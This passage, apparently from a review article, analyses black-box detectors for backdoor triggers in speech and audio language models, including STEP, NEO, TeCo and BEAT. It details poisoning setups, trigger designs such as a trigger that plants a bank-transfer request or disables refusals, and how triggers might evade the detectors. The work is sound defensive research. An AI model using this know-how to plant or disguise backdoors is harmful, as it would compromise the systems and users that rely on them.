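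A flip alone could mean that the square covered something important, so NEO has a second step. Suppose covering one patch changes the label from "7" to "2". NEO then pastes the covered pixels onto clean pictures of a 2. If most of these pictures also change label, the pixels probably contain a trigger.

Udeshi and colleagues tested NEO on sets of 500 pictures, 50 of them triggered. It detected 76% of the triggered traffic signs, 86% of the triggered faces and all the triggered digits. On faces, the pasting step removed all 39 false alarms without losing a detection. On traffic signs, it reduced false alarms from 15 to 8 but lost 2 of the 40 detections.

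For speech, Wang and colleagues replaced ten random segments of each recording, each 100 milliseconds long, with noise of the same average power. They do not mention the pasting step. They point out that JingleBack, TrojanRoom and EmoBack alter the whole recording, so masking one segment cannot remove the trigger. In a ten-second recording, a mask covers 1% and leaves the attacker's echo or musical effect on the other 99%. Masking a tenth of a second rarely changes the model's output on benign speech either, so *c* and *s* are both close to 100%. Udeshi and colleagues list triggers spread over the input as NEO's weakness.

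That explanation doesn't cover SineTone, Natural and Ultrasonic, whose triggers are separate sounds. Wang and colleagues do not report how long these sounds lasted, although they describe SineTone and Natural as adding "localized signal patterns". The papers they cite for the attacks used a wide range of lengths:

- For SineTone, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, used a 7 kHz tone lasting 150 milliseconds.
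- For Natural, Xin and colleagues made the sound as long as the recording in their main tests, which was one second for spoken commands. In a separate test, a sound lasting 100 milliseconds still succeeded more than 90% of the time.
- For Ultrasonic, Koffas and colleagues used tones lasting between 20 milliseconds and one second, and sometimes split a tone into five pieces spread across the recording.

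NEO could have failed at any of these trigger lengths. A single 100-millisecond mask leaves most of a trigger that lasts as long as the recording. It also leaves at least 50 milliseconds of a 150-millisecond tone, which may be enough to activate the backdoor, since the ultrasonic study found that some networks could learn to respond to a tone of only 20 milliseconds.

A mask could cover a shorter trigger completely, but ten masks placed at random would rarely do so. Suppose a 50-millisecond trigger sits in the middle of a ten-second recording. A 100-millisecond mask can start anywhere in the first 9.9 seconds, but it covers the whole trigger only if it starts in the 50 milliseconds before the trigger. The chance is about 0.5% for one mask and 5% for ten. To be certain of covering the trigger wherever it is, the tester would need 199 overlapping masks, one starting every 50 milliseconds.

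The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether masking can expose a short sound. A fairer test would slide masks of several lengths across the whole recording, then add any suspicious segment to benign recordings, as NEO's pasting step does with pictures.

The search would still take longer in speech. NEO assumes that a trigger is always in the same part of the picture, so once it finds the position, it checks only that position in later pictures. An audio trigger may work anywhere in a recording. Koffas and colleagues, in their study of tones, trained a large command recogniser with the tone in one position and tested it in others. The attack worked in every position they tried when the network averaged its features over the recording, but only in the original position when it did not. The x-vector network in *STEP* also averages over time, so a tester may have to repeat the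 search for each recording. The pasting step should be easier, however, because the tester can add the suspicious segment anywhere in a benign recording.

### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

Liu, Li and colleagues introduced TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023). TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, each at five strengths. For each type of corruption, it records the lowest strength that changes the model's label, or 6 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger.

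TeCo therefore measures how unevenly a label survives different kinds of damage, not how well it survives overall. Liu and colleagues found that benign pictures lost their labels at similar strengths under most kinds of damage, while triggers withstood some kinds well and broke quickly under others. TeCo's average AUROC was 94.3% across seven attacks and several datasets and networks. They also trained models to hide this difference. For one attack on one dataset, this reduced the AUROC from 86.8% to 59.1% while the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time, but on two other datasets the AUROC was still about 91%.

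Wang and colleagues describe TeCo differently, as a test that looks for triggered inputs whose labels stay "suspiciously" consistent under corruption. They suspect that the triggers withstood the corruptions better than speech did. If consistency counted as suspicious, that would have put TeCo's AUROC above 50%, but it was below 50%. Their explanation makes sense only if the score measured spread, so they probably ran the original algorithm and described it inaccurately.

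An invented example shows how a spread score can go wrong. It uses five kinds of corruption, the number that Wang and colleagues used.

| Recording | Strength at which the label first flips | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign speech | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.4 |
| Trigger that breaks under only one corruption | 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.0 |
| Trigger that never breaks | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Trigger that always breaks immediately | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

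TeCo would correctly rank the trigger that breaks under one corruption as more suspicious than benign speech. It would give the other two triggers the same score and rank both as less suspicious than benign speech, even though one is maximally robust and the other maximally fragile.

Either cause could therefore explain the TrojanRoom result. Wang and colleagues' explanation implies that the room echo survived the corruptions, but their own distortion test detected the same trigger as fragile. A trigger that broke quickly under all five corruptions would fit that result better, but it would fit less well with the original TrojanRoom experiments, in which the trigger withstood filtering. The corruption strengths at which individual recordings flipped would show which cause is correct, but Wang and colleagues do not report them.

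### Reversing the score

Treating low TeCo scores as suspicious would raise the AUROC for TrojanRoom from 4.77% to 95.23% and cut the equal error rate from 95.59% to 4.41%. TeCo would then beat STRIP's AUROC of 76.23% on the room echo, even though STRIP uses probabilities.

Reversing TeCo's score would give an average AUROC of 87.6% on the six attacks other than Ultrasonic. TeCo therefore separated triggered recordings from benign ones, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Reversing the scores of SCALE-UP or NEO would barely help, because their AUROCs are near 50% and would stay there.

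The reversal would lower the result for Ultrasonic from 85.36% to 14.64%. This trigger may behave like the one in the example that breaks under only one corruption. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024), a study of backdoors in Whisper, notes that low-pass filters can disable ultrasonic triggers. If one of the five corruptions removed high frequencies and the others left the tone intact, the spread would be large. Wang and colleagues do not name the corruptions, so this is only a guess.

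A tester without triggered examples can't know whether a trigger will score above or below normal, because benign recordings show only what a normal score is. The 95.23% figure relies on choosing the direction after seeing the results, which would overstate how well the test works in practice. Image testers have the same problem. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.3% for STRIP on one attack and 28.3% on another, using the same dataset and type of network.

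The tester could instead flag scores that are unusually high or unusually low. To keep false alarms at about 5%, for example, the tester could set thresholds that mark off the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of benign scores. This would miss some triggers that a one-sided test in the right direction would catch, but it could detect both the ultrasonic tone and the room echo.

A two-sided test can still confuse benign and triggered recordings when the standard deviation is low. A very clear benign recording might keep its label under every corruption, which would give a standard deviation of zero, the same as for a trigger that always breaks or never breaks. It would help to also record the average corruption strength at which the label first flips. In the example, this average is 4 for benign speech, 6 for the trigger that never breaks and 1 for the trigger that always breaks. The tester could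 then distinguish a clear benign recording from a fragile trigger, but not from a trigger that never breaks, because both would have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of zero. Separating those two requires an alteration strong enough to destroy the speech.

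## Combining the two relations, and results on other models and in real rooms

Mixing and distortion tests miss different triggers, so STEP, Wang and colleagues' detector, runs both on every recording and flags the recording if the combined score is high enough.

### From two tests to one decision

The tester prepares STEP once for each model. The tester takes a set of benign recordings, makes 11 distorted and 15 mixed copies of each, and notes which labels flip. One detector learns the normal pattern of flips under distortion, and another learns the normal pattern under mixing. The tester then scores some benign recordings held out from training and uses the results to scale both detectors' scores from 0 to 1.

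The next step is to decide how much each detector should count. Wang and colleagues use inverse-variance weighting, which favours the detector whose scores vary less among benign recordings. If *σ*_P² is the variance of the distortion scores and *σ*_B² that of the mixing scores, the weight on mixing is

*β* = (1/*σ*_B²) ÷ (1/*σ*_P² + 1/*σ*_B²),

and the distortion score gets the remaining 1 − *β*.

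Suppose the benign distortion scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the mixing scores 0.2. The variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so *β* is 25 ÷ (100 + 25), or 0.2. The combined score is then 0.8 times the distortion score plus 0.2 times the mixing score, as in these invented cases:

| Recording | Distortion score | Mixing score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benign speech | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
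| Mumbled benign speech | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Steady-tone trigger | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Room-echo trigger | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Finally, the tester sets a threshold using the same benign recordings. If 5% of them score above 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 should give false alarms on about 5% of benign recordings. The echo scores well above that threshold and the tone only slightly above it.

The tone comes so close to the threshold because the weights reflect how steady each detector is on benign speech, not how well it finds triggers. Inverse-variance weighting suits two independent measurements of the same quantity, where the steadier one should count for more, but STEP's detectors measure different things. In an extreme case, a model's preprocessing might cancel every distortion, as normalisation cancels a change in volume. All benign recordings would then get the same distortion score, so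 the variance would be zero and the formula would put all the weight on a test that cannot detect triggers.

The paper's equation computes the variances from the rescaled scores, but its pseudocode computes them from the raw scores, so the resulting weights can differ.

### A missing detail in the detectors

Each detector is a one-class support vector machine with a linear kernel. It computes a weighted sum of the features and treats a low total as unusual. The features here are flips, which are never negative. Under the standard definition of the method, the weights can't be negative either, so a recording with many flips can never look less normal than one with none.

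This works for mixing, where benign speech flips often and a robust trigger rarely does, but it is the wrong way round for distortion. A benign recording might flip under none of the 11 settings and an echo trigger under four, yet the detector could not rank the echo as more unusual. With Wang and colleagues' setting, the exact solution is even worse if more than 5% of the training recordings never flip, because every weight is then zero and all recordings get the same score. Subtracting the benign average from each feature, a common precaution, has the same result.

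One solution is to record a 1 in the distortion branch when the label stays the same and a 0 when it flips. Benign recordings then have high totals and fragile triggers low ones. The tester doesn't need triggered recordings to choose this scoring, because the invariance relation already predicts which kind of recording will flip more often. The paper records a 1 for a flip, however, and doesn't mention scaling, centring or reversing the features. Its good results for the distortion branch suggest that the code handles the problem, but a team following the text literally might build a detector that doesn't work.

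### Results for the seven triggers

The combined detector had an average AUROC of 97.92% and an average equal error rate of 4.54% on the x-vector speaker identification model.

| Attack | Trigger | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | Very high tone | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| SineTone | Steady tone | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Natural | Environmental sound | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| EmoBack | Emotional prosody | 97.65% | 6.78% |
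| PBSM | Raised pitch and a short added sound | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| TrojanRoom | Room echo | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| JingleBack | Musical effect on the whole recording | 94.96% | 8.13% |

STEP's EER averages about 0.3% on the three added sounds and 7.7% on the other four triggers, a large difference that the overall average obscures. STRIP, the mixing test that uses probabilities, already detected the added sounds almost perfectly, so STEP's advantage is on the other four. Its AUROC is about 20 points higher than STRIP's on emotional prosody and room echo, and about 6 points higher on PBSM and JingleBack.

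Combining the branches raised the AUROC for emotional prosody and room echo compared with distortion alone, but it slightly worsened the EER, from 6.60% to 6.78% for prosody and from 6.56% to 7.53% for echo. Mixing contributes little information about these triggers, so adding its score also adds noise. The benefit of combining is that the tester doesn't have to know in advance which kind of trigger to look for.

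Wang and colleagues report that the method needs 26 queries per recording, plus one to get the original label. They note that the copies can go through the model in a single batch. That helps a company that runs its own model, but a customer who pays a speech service per request would pay 27 times as much.

### Other networks and other tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether STEP depends on one model by keeping the alterations and settings the same and retraining only the detectors, using benign recordings from each new model. The command recognisers classify each recording as one of ten words, silence or "unknown".

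| Network | Task | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | Speaker identification | 97.92% | 4.54% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speaker identification | 98.32% | 3.59% |
| x-vector | Spoken commands | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network | Spoken commands | 92.6% | 10.6% |
| Recurrent network | Spoken commands | 91.5% | 11.7% |
| d-vector | Speaker verification | 99.8% | 1.2% |

ECAPA-TDNN is a refinement of the x-vector design, so the second row is a fairly easy test of the paper's conclusion that the signal doesn't depend on the architecture. The three command recognisers give a better comparison because they share a task and a dataset. Among them, replacing the x-vector network with a convolutional or recurrent one more than doubled the EER. Xin and Lv also found that their mixing test usually missed more triggers on a recurrent network than on a convolutional one.

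The verification result is the highest, but it comes from a single attack with a steady tone, one of the easiest triggers to detect. It shows that counting flips can work when the system can only accept or reject. Whether STEP can detect an echo or an emotional voice in such a system is still unknown.

Using the same alterations on every network is risky because some networks tolerate them much better than others. After Xiong and colleagues removed everything above 3.4 kHz from their test recordings, RawNet3, a network that works directly on the waveform, still labelled 94.1% of benign recordings correctly. The x-vector network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 13.4%, so the filter no longer tests an invariance relation for that network. STEP's networks may tolerate filtering better because their training included data augmentation, but checking this would require the filter settings and benign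 flip rates, which are unpublished.

### Playback in a meeting room

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the triggers through a loudspeaker: the tone, the environmental sound and the room echo. For each trigger, they played ten clips for a speaker identification model and ten for a command recogniser. Three phones in a meeting room captured the sound, giving 180 recordings. The attack succeeded on all 90 recordings for speaker identification and on about 85 of the 90 for commands. STEP detected all of the successful attacks.

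Even with no misses, a sample of this size can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If the 175 recordings were independent, a true miss rate of 1.7% would still produce no misses one time in twenty. But three phones recorded each clip, so the recordings were not independent. Counting the 60 clips instead raises that rate to 4.9%, and for any one trigger, with 20 clips, it is 14%. If STEP missed 7.53% of echo clips, its error rate in the digital test, it would still catch all 20 about 21% of the time. The playback result is therefore consistent with the digital one but doesn't show that detection is better in a real room. The experiment used only one room, so it also can't show how much results vary between rooms.

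More seriously, the paper reports no benign recordings played through the same loudspeaker. Playback adds echo and noise, which could make benign speech look unusual to a detector trained on clean files. A detector that flagged everything the phones recorded would also have caught every attack. Replaying a few hundred benign clips in the same room would have measured the false-alarm rate.

The echo trigger's success is surprising because a change of room usually breaks it. In the playback test, the meeting room added its own echo, yet the trigger still worked every time on the speaker model and 93.3% of the time on commands. The phones may have been so close to the loudspeaker that they picked up little of the room's echo. Whatever the reason, an echo this mild would not have exposed the trigger, so STEP must have relied on stronger echoes or other alterations.

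Playback can also affect some networks more than others. For each of three networks, Xiong and colleagues played 200 triggered recordings from a phone to a computer one metre away. Their delay-based trigger succeeded 99.0% of the time on the x-vector network, 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and 78.0% on RawNet3. STEP's playback test used only the x-vector network.

### Why a few different relations can be enough

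STEP's gain from combining two relations has a parallel in ordinary software. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) trained students for three hours and asked them to propose relations for five Java programs. The students found 99 valid relations. The researchers then planted thousands of small faults and compared the relations with two kinds of random testing. One had no oracle, so it could detect only crashes, while the other used the correct program as a full oracle.

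They measure the share of the gap between these two that the relations close. If crashes reveal 100 faults, the oracle 500 and the relations 460, the relations close 360/400 of the gap, or 90%. Depending on the program, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough, on average, to reach 90%. The study covers five programs, and the 90% refers to the gap. Chen and colleagues' 2018 review appears to describe the same study, but it reports six programs and 90% of the faults.

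Single relations were much less dependable. Of the 99 relations, 19 closed at least 90% of the gap, but 14 closed less than 10%. To test whether variety helps, Liu and colleagues asked four experienced assessors to group similar relations. The researchers then compared sets that took each relation from a different group with sets chosen at random. The varied sets found significantly more faults, and did so more consistently, in 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program.

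The same reasoning favours combining mixing with distortion over combining two similar distortions, such as low-pass filtering and resampling. But adding relations risks more false alarms in speech than in software. The correct Java programs satisfied all 99 relations, so another relation could reveal more faults without raising a false alarm. With benign speech, any alteration sometimes changes the model's output, so each added relation can cause more false alarms.

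### How strong the evidence is

All of STEP's results come from one group's preprint, and no other group appears to have repeated them. Some members of the group also created TrojanRoom, which makes it more likely that they reproduced that attack faithfully. The tables give one figure for each result, with no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tested one to five attacks on one to three types of model. By that standard, STEP's test is broad, with seven main attacks and five network designs. Only 10% of the papers used STEP's poisoning rate of 20%, and the most common rates were 1% and 5%.

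Mixing doesn't seem to need such heavy poisoning to detect added sounds. Xin and Lv poisoned only 1% of their data, and their mixing test still caught most triggered recordings. No similar evidence exists for the echo and prosody triggers, which STEP finds mainly through distortion. If the link between trigger and label were weaker, these triggers might break more easily, which would help the distortion branch detect them. But they might instead behave more like ordinary speech, which wouldn't help.

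Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on images, which show that a published result can transfer badly. One defence they tested was SCALE-UP, whose original paper reported average AUROCs above 90%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, attacks still succeeded 48.6% of the time against SCALE-UP at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 84.3% of the time at a rate of 20%. These are averages over several attacks and networks. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they say probably made some defences look worse than they are. STEP also keeps its settings fixed, and nobody has tested it in a comparable way.

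Other recent defences offer only indirect support. Xin and Lv's SpeechGuard (2024 conference, online 2026) needs the model's probabilities, and they tested it only on added sounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) includes a backdoor detector for one type of trigger, PBSM. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), Rong, Huang and colleagues change the meaning of a text prompt and check whether the model's answer and confidence change too. This change relation worked across several architectures and datasets, but they tested it on multimodal language models rather than speech classifiers.

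The networks in STEP are also small by current standards. *You Are the Trigger* likewise says that earlier attacks using properties of the speech itself focused on small classification models.

### Attackers who know the test

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to evade both branches. To evade the distortion branch, a trigger has to survive noise, filtering and echo. They suggest that such a trigger must be present throughout the signal, which would tend to make it dominate when the tester mixes in other speech, so the mixing branch would detect it.

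They didn't test this argument, and they describe it as an open problem. In Abad and colleagues' review, about 58% of defences considered an attacker who adapts to them. In some experiments, attackers who knew about SCALE-UP and TeCo greatly reduced the AUROCs of these two tests, although each test checks for only one kind of anomaly.

GDBACK, the delay-based attack, is a useful case even though its designers weren't trying to evade STEP. One of them is Tsong Yueh Chen, the first author of the 1998 report that introduced metamorphic testing. Xiong and colleagues measured how well benign recognition and the trigger survived noise and echo on ECAPA-TDNN:

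| Alteration | Accuracy on benign recordings | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Noise, 20 dB quieter | 81.7% | 99.1% |
| Noise, 5 dB quieter | 45.8% | 98.2% |
| Echo lasting 0.2 seconds | 83.2% | 96.2% |
| Echo lasting 0.8 seconds | 40.2% | 82.0% |

The trigger survives better than the speaker's identity in every row, so a distortion branch that looks for extra flips would tend to rank these triggered recordings as safer than benign ones. The mixing branch should catch them, because the trigger also survives much better than the speech when a loud second voice is present. This pattern follows from Wang and colleagues' argument, but nobody has run STEP on GDBACK to confirm it.

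The two demands don't always conflict, since ordinary speech meets both. A speaker's identity usually survives mild noise but is often lost when a second voice is mixed in, which is why benign recordings pass both branches. A trigger evades STEP if *s* is close to *c* under both kinds of alteration, so a trigger that behaved enough like speech could evade it in principle. Emotional prosody already comes close under mixing, and a genuinely emotional speaker, whose voice carries no traces of editing software, might pass both branches.

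## Systems that return text instead of a label

STEP counts label flips, which works because a label either changes or stays the same. A transcript can also change slightly, as when filtering turns "lights" into "light", and nobody would suspect a trigger from that. A tester therefore has to measure how much the text has changed. Wang and colleagues suggest using the character error rate, or the share of words or word pieces that match. They leave this extension to future work, and they tested only systems that return a label or an accept-or-reject decision.

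### Measuring a change in a transcript

The character error rate is the measure that Hussain and colleagues used to detect adversarial examples. The word error rate counts whole words instead. If turning one transcript into the other takes *S* substitutions, *D* deletions and *I* insertions, and the first transcript has *N* words, the rate is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*.

Developers normally use the correct transcript as the first one. A tester who doesn't have it can use the transcript of the unaltered recording.

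Suppose two people say "dim the lights" to a voice assistant, and one recording carries a trigger for "unlock the door". A low-pass filter disables the trigger but also makes the assistant miss the final "s" in "lights".

| Recording | Transcript before filtering | Transcript after filtering | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | dim the lights | dim the light | 7% | 33% |
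| Triggered | unlock the door | dim the light | 73% | 67% |

The benign transcript changes by one character in 14. The triggered one needs 11 edits, compared with 15 characters in the longer transcript. The word error rate separates the two less clearly because it counts "light" as entirely wrong. A tester could set the threshold by filtering benign recordings and measuring how much their transcripts normally change.

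Transcripts also suit the change relation. A long benign transcript will rarely stay identical after a second voice is mixed in, so *c*, the chance that a benign output survives, is close to zero. If the backdoor replaces every transcript with one fixed sentence and the trigger survives mixing, the model will keep returning that sentence whatever the second person says. The survival rates of triggered and benign outputs could then differ by nearly 100 percentage points.

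### Backdoors that change only a few words

Some backdoors leave most of the transcript correct. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of Whisper on spoken instructions for a robotic vehicle. They attached sounds such as a car horn or a finger snap to some recordings and added a command such as "reboot" or "turn left" to their transcripts. With 5% of the data poisoned, the sounds produced the extra command about 90% of the time when they came before or after speech.

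If a filter disables the trigger in an 18-word instruction, "reboot" disappears from the transcript and the other 18 words stay the same. The word error rate is one in 19, or about 5%. A harmless mistake in a short command can produce a higher rate. A tester could instead list the commands in each transcript and check whether one has disappeared.

The backdoors in *You Are the Trigger* respond to a particular person's voice, and one of them only adds or removes a negation. If the speaker says "I did sign the contract", the transcript might read "I did not sign the contract". Removing the trigger changes four of the transcript's 27 characters, or 15%. A semantic similarity score may not catch this change, because two sentences about signing the same contract can look very similar. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence contradicts another, may work better.

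This backdoor was also hard for its designers to measure. They had no correct transcripts of the target speaker, so they used transcripts from a larger Whisper model. That model disagreed with the one under test on about 11% of words even without an attack, so they scored only the words that the attack was meant to change. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 35.0% of suitable recordings, compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model. A tester can't copy this method exactly without knowing which words to check.

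In another experiment, the backdoor added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript, which then went to a language model that could make transfers in a simulated bank. Whisper added the request to 93.2% of the target speaker's transcripts. When it did, the four language models tested made the transfer between 47.9% and 82.3% of the time, on average. A tester can compare the actions of a system like this instead of its transcripts. If the system makes a transfer with the original audio but not with the filtered audio, that is suspicious even if the transcripts are similar.

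### Whether triggers in recognisers break

Wang and colleagues expect the invariance relation to work on transcripts because filtering and resampling neutralised the background-music trigger in *TrojanModel*. That attack did not retrain the recogniser, so its trigger may be more fragile than one a model learned from many poisoned recordings.

The voice trigger in *You Are the Trigger* gives a less consistent result. The actor Judi Dench's voice triggered a backdoor that replaced Whisper's whole transcript with "I am hacked". The researchers trained three versions of the model and altered new recordings of her voice.

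| Alteration | Average attack success | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 14.3 points |
| Echo lasting 0.3 seconds | 83.5% | 25.4 points |
| Noise, 10 dB quieter than the speech | 81.4% | 27.7 points |
| Telephone filter, 300 to 3,400 Hz | 53.2% | 49.0 points |

The figures for the telephone filter imply that the trigger worked more than 96% of the time in one model, less than 3% in another, and about 60% in the third. The same attack on the same speaker can therefore produce a fragile trigger in one training run and a robust one in the next. If benign transcripts survive the filter, the invariance relation would easily expose the fragile trigger and miss the robust one. The experiment did not measure how accurately the models transcribe other people's filtered speech, so *c* is unknown.

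Voice anonymisation had a larger effect. One method, which shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive, reduced the attack's success rate to 7.3% in Whisper models that targeted the actor Dev Patel and 3.4% in those that targeted the actor Naomi Watts. When the attacker had included anonymised recordings in the training data, however, the success rates on anonymised speech rose to 74.0% and 99.1%.

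### Audio language models

An audio language model takes a recording, usually with a written instruction, and writes a free-form reply. It can transcribe speech, answer questions about the speaker, or carry out a spoken request, so a tester may have to check several kinds of output from the same model.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, trained such a model to report a recording's words and the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They attacked one output at a time, using a 220-millisecond typewriter click as the trigger. The transcription attack produced the attacker's fixed sentence for 99.2% of triggered recordings, and the emotion attack produced "angry" for 93.7%. Each attack was meant to leave the other outputs normal, so a tester who compared only transcripts could miss the emotion backdoor.

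A single click could change the emotion, but replacing a transcript required repeating the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers suggest that each click affects only nearby speech. Covering one click would therefore leave the rest of the trigger in place.

They also tested whether the backdoors survive when a developer reuses part of the attacked model. They kept the part that processes sound fixed and trained the other parts on clean data. The transcription backdoor stopped working, but the emotion backdoor still succeeded 63.5% of the time.

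In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared five acoustic features as triggers in the models Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-O. They built a set of 2,000 examples covering nine kinds of risk, such as fraud and hacking, and put a trigger in 5% of the training data. The backdoored models were meant to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

Lin and colleagues then tried to remove the triggers with a voice-activity detector, which keeps only the parts of a recording that contain speech. The table gives averages over the three models. Its last column is a prediction from earlier speech results, because the study tested neither relation.

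| Trigger | Attack success | Success after removing non-speech | Relation most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 83.3% | Invariance, by changing the speed again |
| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | Invariance, if the alteration changes the delivery |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | Change, by mixing in speech, or invariance, by removing non-speech |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | Invariance, by changing the accent |
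| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | Neither, because the trigger rarely works |

Emotion is the hardest trigger to classify, because Lin and colleagues' formula treats it as a quiet signal added to the speech, but emotion normally shapes the whole voice. If their trigger was an added signal, mixing might expose it too. Volume failed as a trigger, which fits the earlier failure of SCALE-UP, since a model that cancels differences in loudness can't easily learn to respond to them.

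On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the models answered 53.0% of requests with the accent trigger and about 45% of those without it, so most of the trigger's apparent success came from a general failure to refuse.

Checking for refusal again gives the tester a yes-or-no result. If the model answers a harmful request but refuses it after the tester removes the background noise, the noise probably contained a trigger. This comparison produces few false alarms only if the model still answers harmless requests after the alteration. Lin and colleagues report how often the models refused harmful requests without a trigger (99.8% for the noise backdoor after filtering), but not how often they answered harmless ones.

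Removing non-speech may work less well when the trigger is close to speech. *Hidden in Plain Sound* used the same voice-activity detector, which almost eliminated the finger-snap and hydraulic-lift triggers. But a car horn that followed speech still worked about 60% of the time, down from about 90% without the detector.

### Joining the input to a harmful request

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a black-box test for text models with backdoors that switch off refusals. Comparing replies to a suspicious request is difficult because the attacker's output depends on what the user asks for. BEAT instead checks how the suspicious request affects the reply to a second request, the probe, which the model normally refuses. One probe asks for a program to hack into a government database.

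In this metamorphic test, the source input is the probe alone, and the follow-up input is the probe joined to the suspicious text. A correct model should refuse both. If the text contains a trigger, the model may comply with the second, which violates the relation. The probe needs to be a harmful request that the model usually refuses. The model would answer a harmless probe with or without a trigger, and if it often answered a harmful one, there would be few refusals for the trigger to remove. Yi and colleagues therefore start with ten harmful requests and choose the one that gets the most consistent replies.

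BEAT collects ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the suspicious text added. It keeps only the first ten words of each reply, where refusals usually appear, and another model converts these openings into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is the smallest average change in meaning needed to turn one set of replies into the other, and a high score is suspicious. Suppose all ten replies to the probe are refusals, but eight become answers after the tester adds the suspicious text. If the distance between a refusal and an answer is 0.9, and all refusals are identical, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

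BEAT's average AUROC was 99.6% across eight kinds of attack, with Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo among the models tested. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected every triggered input in the main experiments. An invariance test translated each input into another language and back, then compared the meaning of the model's replies to the two versions. Its average AUROC was lower, between 81.0% and 95.6% depending on the attacks and the data, and it detected only 31% to 76% of triggered inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

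BEAT works well because it looks for a trigger that survives without having to destroy benign content. Let *c* be the chance that a benign input leaves the refusal in place, and *s* the chance that a trigger still works when joined to the probe. Refusals then disappear at a rate of *s* for triggered inputs and 1 − *c* for benign ones, a difference of

*s* − (1 − *c*) = *s* + *c* − 1.

If *s* is 90% and *c* is 98%, the difference is 88 points. A change relation treats a surviving output as suspicious, so its difference is *s* − *c*, or −8 points with the same values. Benign inputs would then look slightly more suspicious than triggered ones.

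The test is weaker when adding the probe disrupts the trigger. Yi and colleagues tried a trigger based on sentence structure, which the probe can alter, and the AUROC fell to 93.7%. Averaging over three probes raised it to 96.5%.

### What BEAT would need to work on audio

Yi and colleagues tested only text models. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Fortier and colleagues tried a similar probe on their audio models, and *You Are the Trigger* tested other defences. For BEAT to work on audio, the model must reliably refuse some requests. Most of the backdoored models in *Hidden in the Noise* meet this condition, since they refused nearly all harmful requests when no trigger was present.

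An ordinary speech recogniser transcribes harmful and harmless sentences alike, so a test that relies on it treating them differently is not suitable. A tester could instead join the suspicious recording to a clip of known words and check whether those words still appear in the transcript. This should expose a backdoor that replaces the whole transcript, but not one that only adds a word such as "reboot" to the end.

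The trigger must also keep working when the tester adds the probe. Fortier and colleagues' single click could not control a whole transcript, so a click in the suspicious recording might not affect a spoken probe several seconds later. A trigger based on fast speech might fail if the probe is at normal speed, much as the sentence-structure trigger became harder to detect in text. Overlaying the probe on the recording, instead of placing it before or after, would bring back the problems of mixing.

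Many audio language models accept written instructions, which may offer a way around this problem. The tester could type the harmful request and submit the suspicious recording unaltered, to keep any trigger intact. This would work only if a trigger in the recording also stops the model from refusing a typed request, and if benign recordings, including noisy ones and those that contain unrelated requests, do not. The tester could check the second condition with benign recordings alone, but would need a backdoored model to check the first.

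## False alarms on ordinary speech

Invariance relations often fail on speech systems that have no known backdoor. Software testers have collected such failures since 2018 because they use the same relations to find ordinary mistakes.

### Four tests without a trigger

*Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that tests whether a speech recogniser returns the same transcript after any of eight alterations to a recording, such as adding white noise, applying a filter, or changing the pitch, speed or volume. Because small distortions add up, the tool alters a recording's volume, speed and clarity at most once each. The researchers tested DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source recogniser, starting from 100 recordings that it had transcribed perfectly. They chart the average error rates of the altered copies but give no failure count. They warn that an alteration can produce a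 false positive when the original recording is noisy or quiet, so they checked by hand that all 100 were clear.

*ASTER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds artificial stuttering to recordings, which should leave the transcript unchanged. It splits a word with a short silence, stretches or repeats a syllable, repeats a word, or inserts a filler such as "um". On the altered recordings, four open-source recognisers had word error rates of 23.1% to 26.6%. Three commercial services had lower rates, at 12.3% for Microsoft, 15.7% for Google and 16.2% for IBM. The tool reports a failure when the new transcript differs enough in meaning from the original text, and people then check the report. About 31.4% of the reported failures were false positives. Some altered recordings were so distorted that people could not make out the words either.

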